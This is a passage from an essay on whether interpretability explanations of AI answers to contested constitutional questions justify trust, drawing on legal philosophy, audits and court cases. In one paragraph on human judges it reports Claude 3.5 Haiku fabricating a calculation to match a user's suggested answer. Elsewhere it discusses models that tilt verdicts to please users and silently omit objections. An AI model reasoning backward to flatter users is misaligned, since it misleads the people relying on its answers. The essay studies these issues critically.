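Suppose a model passes all of these tests, so the considerations in its opinion did produce its verdict. The verdict is then justified, according to the second premise of the argument for trust, if those considerations were of the right kind. Whether this follows depends on how the way a conclusion was reached relates to the reasons that support it. Legal philosophers were debating that relation in the case of judges long before chatbots existed.

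### Reaching a conclusion and supporting it

In 1961 the legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge arrives at a decision, which may involve hunches, emotions and temperament, from whether good reasons support it. He called these discovery and justification. He gave the example of a scientist who writes 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper, pulls one out of a hat and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. This is an absurd way to choose a vaccine, but only trials can show whether the vaccine works, and their outcome doesn't depend on how it was chosen.

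*Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) recounts how Wasserstrom hoped to settle a quarrel between formalists, who described judging as deduction from legal rules, and legal realists, who thought this description false. He thought the realists were studying discovery, or how judges reach their decisions, and the formalists justification, or how judges support them, so both could be right.

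Interpretability can show how a model reached its verdict, for example that a statute or a user's wishes led to it. The second premise relies on an inference from how the model reached the verdict to whether the verdict is justified, and that inference can fail in several ways.

### Four cases

A model might faithfully apply originalism and answer that states may ban abortion before viability, because the public of 1868 would not have understood the Fourteenth Amendment to forbid such bans. Researchers might then find that the verdict changes when they alter the historical evidence but not when they alter the user's political party. This would be useful to an originalist, but a reader who thinks that constitutional meaning develops over time would learn only which premise she rejects, and would have no reason to change her mind about abortion. The explanation shows only that the verdict follows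 if originalism is the right method and the history is accurate, and findings about the model's activations are not evidence about whether originalism is the right method.

Suppose a model bases its verdict on a party label in the prompt, then writes a sound argument for that verdict. The provision it cites does cover the officials in question, and no other law excludes them. A lawyer who has checked each step can believe the conclusion, just as a patient can take a vaccine chosen at random once it has passed its trials. A citizen who can't check the steps has less reason to believe it, because she is relying on the model to have checked them, and it would have defended the opposite verdict for a user from the other party.

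An explanation can also be faithful when the model has misread the rule. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) discusses the sentence "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply", which may require both degrees or accept either. Suppose that the drafters meant either, and said so in published notes that the model has not seen. The model reads the sentence as requiring both and turns away an applicant who has only a law degree. Researchers find that it admits her if they change "and" to "or", but that changing her politics has no effect. The model based its answer on the text of the rule, which is among the most proper considerations, but the answer is still wrong. This is the clearest counterexample to the premise because recognizing the error doesn't depend on controversial values.

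A defender of the premise could reply that the drafters' notes were also a right consideration, and that an answer is justified only if *every* relevant consideration had its proper influence. The premise would then hold, but it would no longer be useful. To confirm this, an investigator would have to know what the proper influences were, and someone who knew that could work out the answer without the model.

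Finally, two models can give faithful explanations and still disagree. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from quartering a "Soldier" in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked two models whether it also stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT said no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude said yes, because the amendment covers any compelled housing of government officials. Nobody tested whether these explanations were faithful. If they were, one model relied on the ordinary meaning of a word and the other on the purpose of the clause, and lawyers regularly rely on both.

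If right considerations were enough to make an answer correct, both of these answers would be correct, which is impossible. The premise might mean only that each answer is reasonable. That is plausible, but then inspecting Lee's Gemini answer could at most have shown that it was reasonable, and Na could accept this and keep her own answer.

### Why careful people stay divided

Some disagreements of this kind may be permanent. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that concepts such as art and democracy produce disputes that no argument can settle, even though every side has good arguments and evidence. He illustrated this with an invented sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or referees. Teams bowl at targets, and the champion is whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, another for spin. Each has supporters who sincerely call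 it the champion and try to persuade others, so the teams compete over what counts as good play as well as over who plays well.

According to Gallie, a concept works like this when people use it to praise an achievement, when they can rank the achievement's several parts differently, and when new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. The people who use the concept must also recognize that others dispute their use. Gallie considered the objection that the teams are just playing different games, which would make their dispute a confusion about a word. He answered that they are playing the same game if they all developed their styles by imitating the same admired model, such as a great team of the past. Constitutional lawyers who disagree about free speech but revere the same text and landmark cases are in a similar position.

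The independence of investigators, which Lee's critics wanted to protect, seems to fit this description. It is a term of praise, and it has parts. Here is how two readers could judge the effect of attendance at Cabinet, with invented numbers:

| Part of independence | How well it survives attendance (0 to 1) | First reader's weight | Second reader's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from orders | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
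| Freedom from apparent pressure | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Control of staff and budget | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The readers agree on every fact in the first column of numbers, but one concludes that the agency stays independent and the other concludes that it does not. With enough work, researchers might find out which weights a model was using. That would be valuable because readers could see whose conception of independence the verdict depended on, but it would not show them which weights to use.

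Pennanen (2021) notes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a long study of this thesis, that its obscurity has led people to interpret it differently. The case against the second premise requires only that nobody has resolved these disputes, not the thesis's strongest version, that they are irresolvable in principle. While they remain unresolved, there is no agreed answer to check the model's against.

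The philosopher John Rawls gave a related account of why reasonable people disagree. He called the causes the burdens of judgment, and in a note in *Political Liberalism* (2005) he describes them roughly as the difficulties of balancing different kinds of evidence and of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* reports that nearly everyone working in this tradition traces deep disagreement to the normal working of human reason, and not simply to prejudice, self-interest or irrationality.

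Rawls introduced these burdens to explain disagreement over religion, morality and philosophy, and looked to a shared political conception for common ground. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Gerald Gaus argues that the burdens apply to constitutions as well. People who share broadly liberal values can still disagree about, for instance, whether a just constitution must protect private property strongly enough to rule out socialism. Gaus points out that Rawls himself expected citizens to vote on fundamental constitutional questions, because public argument would rarely produce close agreement.

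If this is right, interpretability could remove one source of disagreement about an AI's answer and leave the rest. Lee and Na might each get an opinion from a model that had passed every test for partisan influence. Neither could then dismiss the other's opinion as biased. That would be progress, but they would still disagree, because bias was not the only thing dividing them.

### Who decides which considerations are right

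The second premise also requires somebody to say which considerations are of the right kind. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgments in constitutional interpretation, like matter and energy, can move from one person or stage to another but do not disappear. A judge who hands a question to a model still chooses the model and the wording, and either chooses the interpretive method or leaves it to be determined by the model's training.

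The same is true of a judge who has the model inspected, because somebody has to decide which influences are acceptable. If a model's verdict depends partly on how public morality has changed since 1868, an originalist inspector would probably fail the model, while an inspector who believes in a living constitution would probably pass it on the same evidence about its activations. The result of the inspection then depends on the inspector's value judgment, which is harder to notice there because the report looks technical.

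*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* gives several reasons to doubt that the inspectors could be neutral. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and declining to take sides tends to favor whoever is stronger. The paper also argues that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions, so nobody can verify that they were neutral. Interpretability might weaken this last argument for models, since researchers can test what influenced an answer, but it doesn't weaken the other three.

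The paper's positive proposal is to approximate neutrality, since neutrality can be a matter of degree. It describes eight techniques, and their definitions show how different the approximations are. Under "uniform neutrality", a model gives nearly the same answer to a question x whatever it knows about the user:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

K and L are two sets of facts about users, such as their parties. The test on the Cabinet question measured roughly this, using friendly and hostile wording. A model that gave every user the same originalist answer would fully meet this standard. Under "reasonable pluralism", a model presents all the reasonable views, but the paper concedes that people dispute which views are reasonable and that presenting weak views alongside strong ones can mislead. Under "neutrality through diversity", different systems should give varied answers, so the disagreement over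 the Third Amendment is a good sign by that standard.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by checking only for influences that everyone wants to exclude, such as the user's party. Supporters of both Lee and Na could accept such an inspection, but passing it would mean only that the answer was free of those influences.

### Judging the argument and ignoring its origin

If support and origin are separate, there is a case for not looking inside the model at all. Anyone who wants to know whether attendance is constitutional can read the argument and decide whether it is good. According to Silveira, the legal philosophers Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz likewise think that looking at how a judge reached a decision is unnecessary for assessing its justification, and even a hindrance.

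Mathematicians now trust some AI-written proofs without knowing why the model tried any particular step. A model can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that passes is just as good if the model tried a step only to please its user. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to prove, but they can do that without following the proof.

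Constitutional arguments differ from proofs in two ways. The first is that most of the difficulty lies in the premises. Silveira discusses a Canadian insurance case in which a car struck a woman as she opened the trunk of her own car. Which company had to pay depended on whether she was an "occupant". One can validly deduce that company A pays from the premise that she was not an occupant, and that company B pays from the premise that she was. A program like Lean would accept both deductions. Janeček and Sartor describe how builders of early legal software had the same problem. A program could apply the rule "no vehicles in the park" to a bicycle only after someone had specified whether a bicycle is a vehicle, which was the legal question.

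The second difference is that new information can defeat a good legal argument without exposing a mistake in it, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone adds to it. Janeček and Sartor imagine a park guard who enforces a ban on vehicles by stopping a small boy, Tom, from bringing in his bicycle. The guard argues that "vehicle" ordinarily includes bicycles and that Tom has a bicycle. Tom's side replies that the ban is meant to keep the park safe and pleasant, and that keeping out children's bicycles does not serve this purpose. If the second argument is stronger, it defeats the first, even though each step of the guard's argument was reasonable. Software can work out which arguments survive, but only after someone has decided which are stronger.

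For a proof, then, everything that matters is on the page. An opinion can be misleading because of what its author left out, or because she picked three helpful precedents out of ten, and readers can't see either by checking what she included. The origin of the opinion matters because it determines how much they can infer from its silences. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a strong objection to an argument exists. An impartial model would mention such an objection 80% of the time, and a model defending its user's side would mention it 10% of the time (the figures are invented). If the opinion mentions none, the chance that one exists is:

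impartial model: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

partisan model: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The impartial model and the partisan one could write the same opinion, word for word. But a reader can learn something from what the impartial model leaves out, and almost nothing from what the partisan one does.

But courts let the other side answer an argument, so they do not depend on its author being impartial. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find the missing objection and the seven unhelpful precedents. If she finds a strong objection 90% of the time when there is one, and she reports none, the chance that the partisan model's opinion omits one falls from 47% to about 8%. That is lower than the 17% for an impartial model whose opinion nobody has answered. A good opponent can therefore be more useful than a good explanation of what happened inside the model,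 and she needs no access to its activations.

This rejoinder works when a dispute has a capable opponent and an audience that hears her, but it is weaker when either is missing. Someone who reads a politician's post may never see the reply. The opponent may also use a similar model and miss the same things, though the calculation assumed that she would not. Even when both sides have listed every objection, readers still have to weigh them. Many will want to rely on the model's weighing because they do not trust their own, and for them it matters again whether the user's wishes biased it.

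Janeček and Sartor reach a similar position from a lawyer's perspective. They recommend using models to suggest readings and arguments, but hold that a lawyer should accept a reading only on a justification she herself endorses. A lawyer who follows this advice has little need for an explanation of how the model works, because she does not accept a reading just because the model produced it.

### Human judges

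People accept rulings from judges whose minds nobody has inspected, and judges may not reason in the order they write. *Legal Reasoning*, an overview of the psychology, summarizes the realist view as holding that judges reach conclusions first and then justify them. A legal historian writing for the Institute for Advanced Study describes how a chance search of a legal database made him doubt the history of realism he had learned and taught, in which the realists of the 1920s and 1930s overthrew a prevailing belief in mechanical judging.

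Working backwards from a conclusion can be acceptable if the search for supporting reasons can fail. The realist Jerome Frank thought that judges usually start from a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it, but that a judge who cannot find good ones will try another conclusion, unless she is arbitrary or mad. When Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate a cosine, it worked back from the user's suggested answer and supplied whatever number would produce it, so its search could not fail. Researchers could apply Frank's standard to legal answers by pushing a model towards a verdict that the statute plainly rules out and seeing whether it abandons the verdict or invents a premise.

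Whether judges should disclose how they really decided is a long-running question about judicial candor. The legal scholar Bruce Anderson, whose work Silveira develops, thinks a judge should explain how she reached a decision, including what she takes to be her own biases, and then give the legal reasons that authorize it. Silveira argues that a good process adds weight to the justification. In the insurance case, the arbitrator consulted the statute, law reports, a dictionary and the legislation of other provinces before deciding that the woman was not an occupant. He might have reached the same result by guessing, but a reader who can see what he considered has better grounds for accepting it.

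This qualifies Wasserstrom's separation and gives interpretability something to contribute. Evidence that a model had represented the best objection and rejected it, instead of never considering it, would be a modest reason to think better of its verdict. However, people can give a true reason and still leave out a motive. Silveira gives the example of John, who stays home from a party because he feels lazy but tells his wife that they should save the cost of a babysitter. The saving is real and may have helped him decide, so his wife cannot tell from his explanation that he felt lazy. A judge who had to disclose her motives could do the same, and might believe her own account. With a model, researchers can at least remove the stated reason and run it again to see whether its answer changes.

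Some writers conclude that critics hold machines to a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that much human decision-making is opaque too, and that people should expect machines to justify decisions as humans do, with reasons and goals, but not to reveal the mechanism as well. The law professor Andrew Woods, whom Coan and Surden cite, observes that much anxiety about algorithms comes from failing to compare them with people, who often perform far worse. Coan and Surden note that judges' true motives are often opaque even to the judges.

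The comparison is fair, and it rules out rejecting a model merely because its workings are obscure. But Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, replying to the double-standard argument, contend that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. There are also practical reasons to ask for more in constitutional cases. A biased judge affects the cases in front of her, and colleagues with other biases sit beside her or hear the appeal, whereas one widely used model could tilt thousands of opinions the same way. It can also be sensible to ask more of a model simply because it is possible. Researchers can easily give a model the same case 100 times with the parties' names changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

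The standard for judges also suits models in one important respect. A judge who owns shares in a company normally has to step aside from its cases, even if nobody can show that the shares would have changed her ruling. But a judge who owns no shares can still rule wrongly.

### Why it is easier to defeat trust than to establish it

Evidence about what caused an answer is lopsided in the same way. Silveira gives the example of a person who decides by coin flip that it is raining outside, and happens to be right. His belief is true but unjustified. Anyone who relied on his word should stop after learning about the coin flip, but the coin flip doesn't show that it is dry outside. Philosophers call such evidence an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a claim without counting against the claim itself.

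Learning that he had looked out of the window would help only if his eyesight were good, and for weather this is easy to check. On contested constitutional questions, people do not agree on what good eyesight would be. The two lawyers who marked a hundred of a model's decisions earlier, one an originalist and the other a believer in a living constitution, scored it right 80% and 35% of the time. Suppose that it now rules on a new yes-or-no question, and that each lawyer starts at 50%. If the model errs equally often in both directions, their confidence in its verdict should become:

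| What produced the verdict | Originalist | Living constitutionalist |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual legal considerations | 80% | 35% |
| The user's wishes, whatever the law | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row is the same for both lawyers, and they can fill it in without the model's record. A verdict that would have followed the user's wishes in any case is no evidence about the law, so it leaves each of them at 50%. The top row depends entirely on the model's record, which the two lawyers score differently. For the living constitutionalist, learning that the verdict came from honest legal reasoning is a reason to think it wrong.

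Defeat can also be partial. In the invented Cabinet results, the chance that friendly wording had determined a given verdict was between 28% and 39%. If that chance is about one in three, the originalist's confidence would fall from 80% to roughly 70% (⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 80%), so she should trust the answer less but not disregard it. The finding weakens only her reason to trust the verdict because the model gave it. A reader who has checked the model's argument and found it sound has no less reason to accept it, even if the model was pleasing its user.

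We can repair the second premise by adding what the top row requires. The reader then has a reason to believe the answer if the considerations were of the right kind and answers produced in that way have a good record by a standard she accepts. This version is plausible, but much of the support for the answer now comes from the record. The explanation shows that the record applies to the new answer, because it was produced in the same way as the earlier ones.

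Readers of every interpretive school accept the same standard for some questions. Coan and Surden place constitutional disputes on a spectrum, with easy cases, whose outcome almost all lawyers would predict, at one end. A model's record on those cases could satisfy both an originalist and a living constitutionalist, and a faithful explanation would then give both a reason to rely on its next answer. But someone still has to decide which cases are easy, and a lawyer with a stake in the result may be reluctant to admit that her case is easy.

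## Relying on such explanations in public decisions

The third premise of the argument for trust is that people may rely on a justified answer in a contested public decision. A sound opinion from Gemini would not bind anyone, just as a law professor's excellent memorandum does not. How an official could properly use it depends largely on whether the AI advises her, drafts her reasons or makes the decision for her.

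### What officials owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates what someone uses power for from how she uses it and whether she has the right to use it. A city might tow only the cars that block ambulances, yet set the fines by a secret method or hand the job to a company that no law authorizes. Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. Under the third premise, officials may act on an answer if it is good, which leaves out how they may decide and who has the right to.

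Lazar also argues that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the people governing them follow the rules and have the authority they claim. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random. A computer notifies them in secret and keeps no record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable can't prove her appointment and the passer-by can't check it, so Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

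Citizens can't hold an official to account for breaking the rules if they can't tell whether she broke them. That is reason enough for officials to make their decisions open to checking, even if Lazar is wrong about the constables. One could object to Lazar that authority can exist even if nobody can confirm it. For example, the winner of an honestly counted election would still have won if a fire then destroyed the ballots.

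Checking an official's use of AI doesn't usually require looking inside the model. Lazar says that legitimacy does not depend on detailed technical explanations of complex models. The public needs to know which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. Interpretability could help with some of this, though it can't establish who authorized the decision. Lazar recommends that developers, where possible, build models that let people identify how much each feature contributed to a verdict.

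In the Korean case, the duty to explain falls on Lee, who invites people to Cabinet meetings. He can fulfill it by citing the law and answering the objection about independence, whether or not he mentions Gemini. Google may also have a duty to explain. Lazar counts the ability to shape other people's beliefs as power, and the president, his opponents and several journalists all asked Google's Gemini the same constitutional question.

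### What people can do with an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to influence the rules of institutions they can't avoid, plan around those rules, and challenge mistakes. She calls this informed self-advocacy, and she thinks it is important enough to support a right to explanation.

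Vredenburgh's right to explanation mainly requires knowledge of the general rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs. Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, she distinguishes this from knowing how the code carries out those rules and from knowing how the system produced one output on one occasion. An attribution graph is an attempt to provide the last kind of knowledge.

Her best example is Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent debt notices to welfare recipients. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicized this method, people could correct their notices without knowing how the computer had processed their own files.

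Vredenburgh also argues that people rarely need to know the motives behind a single decision. Unfairness is hard to detect in one case, so American discrimination law relies on patterns across many decisions. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that regulators use as a warning sign. The employer may then have to justify its method. A court could monitor an AI adviser in the same way, by comparing its recommendations for government supporters and opponents across hundreds of similar cases.

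But patterns and rules wouldn't satisfy Na, whose complaint was about one answer. Her complaint can still matter, but Vredenburgh's argument suggests that a single chatbot answer is a poor basis for public decisions because it isn't part of a procedure that people could monitor.

### Whose standards an explanation has to meet

An official may give an honest explanation that the people affected still reject. Binns (2017) addresses this problem in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, where he defines one party as accountable to another if it owes them a justification for its conduct and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. A bank might justify refusing a loan by citing the past success of its machine learning methods, but the applicant might distrust machine learning. Judging the justification by the bank's standards would make accountability a formality,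 while judging it by the applicant's would let anyone with unusual standards object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

Binns proposes that decision-makers justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people in a society could accept, an idea known as public reason. He illustrates it with the philosopher David Estlund's point that even if the Pope has a pipeline to God's will, this would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, if an AI had found the right method of constitutional interpretation, its verdict would be correct, but "the model reached it" would not be a reason that people with other methods could share.

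This is a serious problem for the third premise, though public reason may also rule out too much. If reasonable people disagree about constitutions as deeply as Gaus thinks, there may be no shared principle that settles whether the agency's head should attend Cabinet, but somebody still has to decide. Lee can point to his election and to the procedures for challenging him, which his opponents also accept. Gemini has no such standing, and a faithful explanation of its answer wouldn't give it any.

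Binns thinks that opaque models can sometimes be acceptable, though he says people may decide that a justification fails by default if it is just "a neural net produced it". In other cases, a system's goals may matter more than its mechanism. Knowing whether a search engine favors popular or authentic results may be more useful than knowing how it ranks them. For a legal chatbot, it would help to know whether the company trained it to please users or to be accurate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise holds that legitimacy requires a public framework with reasons that ordinary audiences can understand, not the ability to dissect every output.

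### Judging by results

If AI-assisted decisions turn out well, explanations may seem unnecessary. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead, to pursue the benefits people hoped explanations would bring.

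This is persuasive for many routine decisions. If an AI made half as many errors on benefit claims as the present staff, and officials kept the staff because their decision letters were clearer, anyone the staff wrongly refused would have a strong complaint. People also reasonably prefer a medicine that works better to one that doctors understand better.

Lazar replies that the medical case is special because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Political uses of AI often lack all three features. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts reoffending, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. A politician who cites a chatbot against his critics doesn't share their interests.

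Constitutional decisions have some measurable effects. Researchers could compare how often the Korean agency drops cases against the president's allies before and after its head starts attending Cabinet meetings. Lee and Na would both care about the result, though they might disagree about how much change is too much. But this comparison would test the attendance policy and take years, so it wouldn't help anyone decide in October 2026 whether to believe Gemini.

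### Adviser, drafter and decider

None of these four philosophers wrote about presidents citing chatbots. Applied to public decisions of that kind, their principles seem to lead to roughly these positions:

| | AI advises an official | AI drafts her reasons | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazar | Acceptable if she can show how, and by what authority, she decided | Acceptable if she acted on those reasons | Needs democratic authorization, public rules and people who answer for it |
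| Vredenburgh | Acceptable if people can learn the rules and the case for them | Acceptable if people can use the reasons to challenge the decision | Unacceptable for serious harms if people can't learn how to comply |
| Binns | Acceptable if her own case rests on shared principles | The same | Unacceptable if its output is the only justification |
| Taylor | Depends on results | Depends on results | Depends on results |

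The first column is permissive because officials can take ideas from anyone. A president may get a good argument from a law professor or a taxi driver, and he owes the public the argument itself. If Lee had only used Gemini to look up articles and then defended his position himself, none of these views would count against him. But he posted Gemini's answer as an outside opinion, and it gave his position no support beyond the provisions it cited.

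An AI adviser can also end up making the decisions without anyone intending it. If a judge follows an AI's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, the advice may be excellent, or she may have stopped checking it. Her court could find out by occasionally giving her a practice case in which the recommendation contains a deliberate mistake, and seeing whether she catches it. This test would be better evidence of who was deciding than an examination of the model's activations.

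### Opinions that judges sign and AI writes

American courts are now arguing about the use of AI in drafting. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out Judge Henry Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges, and took the case away from him. The legal commentator David Lat called the ruling "a benchslap for the ages" (*Judicial Notice (10.25.26)*, 2026). *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wingate's orders also contained invented quotations and a case that did not exist. A year before the ruling, Wingate had acknowledged that a law clerk used an AI tool, Perplexity, to help draft an order in the case.

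Some of what the text cited was not real, so readers could find these mistakes by looking up the parties and citations, without asking whether the text gave the real reasons for the injunction. The appeal also worked as a remedy, which matters because litigants have few others. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity, which generally protects judges from damages suits over their decisions, covers a judge who allegedly relied entirely on AI in an order.

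Some people don't think judges should be embarrassed to use AI. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, for example, titled his essay on the rise of AI-written opinions *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026). The case for using AI gets stronger as models improve. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' questions. He concluded in July 2025 that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate", though the model sometimes missed the point of a question. Claude Opus 4 is now an old model, and better models and routine checking can largely solve the problem of invented citations.

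Jerome Frank expected a judge who can't find good reasons for a conclusion to try another one. A judge who only has to approve a model's draft loses this test of her own conclusion, because the model may be able to write a competent opinion for either side, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models did. She could restore some of that test by asking for the best opinion on each side before she decides, and then writing in her own words why one is better.

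*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication*, a comparison of courts in Europe, the United States and several Arab countries, recommends confining AI to research and administration in constitutional cases and leaving interpretation to human judges. This is a sensible default, but research and interpretation are hard to separate, because a model that picks ten precedents out of a thousand influences the judge's view of the law.

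According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the American judiciary's efforts to write rules for AI have stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Officials are close to shelving the project.

### Who can inspect the model

A court that wanted evidence from inside a closed model like Gemini would depend on the company, which has the parameters and decides who else may examine them. Litigants have met this obstacle with much simpler software. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant objected that he couldn't examine the proprietary program behind a risk score the court had considered at his sentencing. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 but required that judges receive written warnings about such scores.

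Most citizens couldn't check the evidence themselves, even with access to it. They would have to trust the researchers who examined the model, as they trust the engineers who inspect bridges. But bridge inspectors have established standards, and a bad inspection may end in a visible collapse. Methods for explaining language models are less reliable, and a mistaken explanation of a constitutional answer could go unnoticed indefinitely.

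Vredenburgh would solve the problem of expertise by giving people free experts who act for them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had a caseworker to call who might have told them they had forgotten to sign a form. A litigant facing an AI-assisted ruling would need a lawyer and someone who could test the model. This would be expensive, so courts would probably have to reserve it for cases that already had some evidence of bias.

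Public bodies could instead use open models. Lee's and Na's advisers could then run the same tests on the same model and publish their results. But a company can't recall an open model if people find dangerous uses for it, and the best model for the job may be closed. Officials would also have to publish their standing instructions and any information about the user that the system adds to the prompt, because neither is contained in the model's parameters.

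Another possibility is for each side to choose an auditor and for the company to give both of them access. Even biased auditors can be informative together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that politics influenced an answer. The president's auditor is reluctant to find a problem, and reports one in 20% of the cases where politics had an influence and 1% of those where it didn't. The opposition's auditor is eager to find one, and reports it in 90% and 40% of such cases. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, these invented figures give:

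| Who reports political influence | How often this happens | Chance that it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Both auditors | 6% | 95% |
| Neither auditor | 44% | 5% |
| Only the opposition's | 49% | 44% |
| Only the president's | 1% | 59% |

The public learns a lot when the auditors agree. But about half the time they split along party lines, and that result raises the estimated probability of influence only from 30% to 44%. The two sides could agree beforehand on a third auditor for those cases. They would also need rules to protect the company's secrets, but those rules could keep the auditors from publishing enough for others to check their work.

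Courts could also do the testing themselves. Ho and Martin propose a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, where judges can try the most advanced models. Courts could then test a model on realistic legal tasks before anyone's case depended on it, and keep confidential material out of a company's ordinary service. The judiciary would have to pay for engineers and repeat the tests whenever a model changed. The tests would mainly show a model's outward behavior unless companies agreed to provide access to activations. Judges would be assessing a tool that might save them a great deal of work, so outsiders should be able to see the results.

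### What explanations do to the people who read them

Explanations can make people trust an AI-assisted decision more. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI in reaching a decision against them. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

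| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These effects are substantial, but if the scales ran from 1 to 7, the explanations mostly moved people from distrust to about neutral. People's feeling that the court had treated them with respect seemed to account for 61% to 72% of the effect on trust.

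The release reports no comparison between good and bad explanations, so it gives no evidence that better explanations produced more trust. The importance of respect is a reason to suspect that they might not have, since a court can give a false explanation respectfully. Participants imagining a court case had no way to discover that an explanation was false.

The lower intention to appeal is good news only if people become less likely to appeal the right decisions. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and that explanations affect their appeals in one of two ways (the figures are invented):

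| | Wrong decisions appealed, out of 100 | Right decisions appealed, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone | 50 | 450 |
| An explanation that exposes mistakes | 80 | 270 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the total number of appeals, from 600 to 500 or 350. But the reassuring one leaves 10 more wrong decisions unchallenged, while the informative one leaves 20 fewer. A court that looked only at trust and the number of appeals might miss this difference.

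*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people know when to trust an AI. People who were right 63% of the time worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explaining the AI's individual predictions did not make their joint decisions more accurate, and may have made them slightly less accurate. An earlier study by Lai and Tan had found that explanations improved decisions, but the AI in that study was far better than the people, so they did better by trusting it more in every case. Nobody can justify indiscriminate trust that way on a contested constitutional question, because there is no agreed measure of how much better the AI is.

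In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. Giving litigants a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap. People seemed to prefer human judges largely because they believed these judges were more accurate and thorough. If so, an explanation that made an AI appear thorough would make it seem fairer, whether or not it had been thorough.

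This matters for any theory that ties legitimacy to public acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* defines power as legitimate when the people subject to it can recognize it as rightfully exercised. People can recognize this only if it is true, so an explanation that persuades them to accept an unfair process has misled them. A better version of the Dublin experiment would give some people a right decision and others a wrong one, pair each with a faithful or an unfaithful explanation, and measure whether trust fell when it should.

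How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on why people should be able to challenge a ruling. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of correcting errors from that of respecting litigants, either as rational agents or as members of a community. An approximate explanation might be enough to show respect, but it is much riskier for correcting errors, because a litigant could spend her whole appeal attacking a reason that had no effect on the ruling.

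### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly required explanations of how people and institutions use AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems include those that help judges interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and those intended to influence elections or referendums. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

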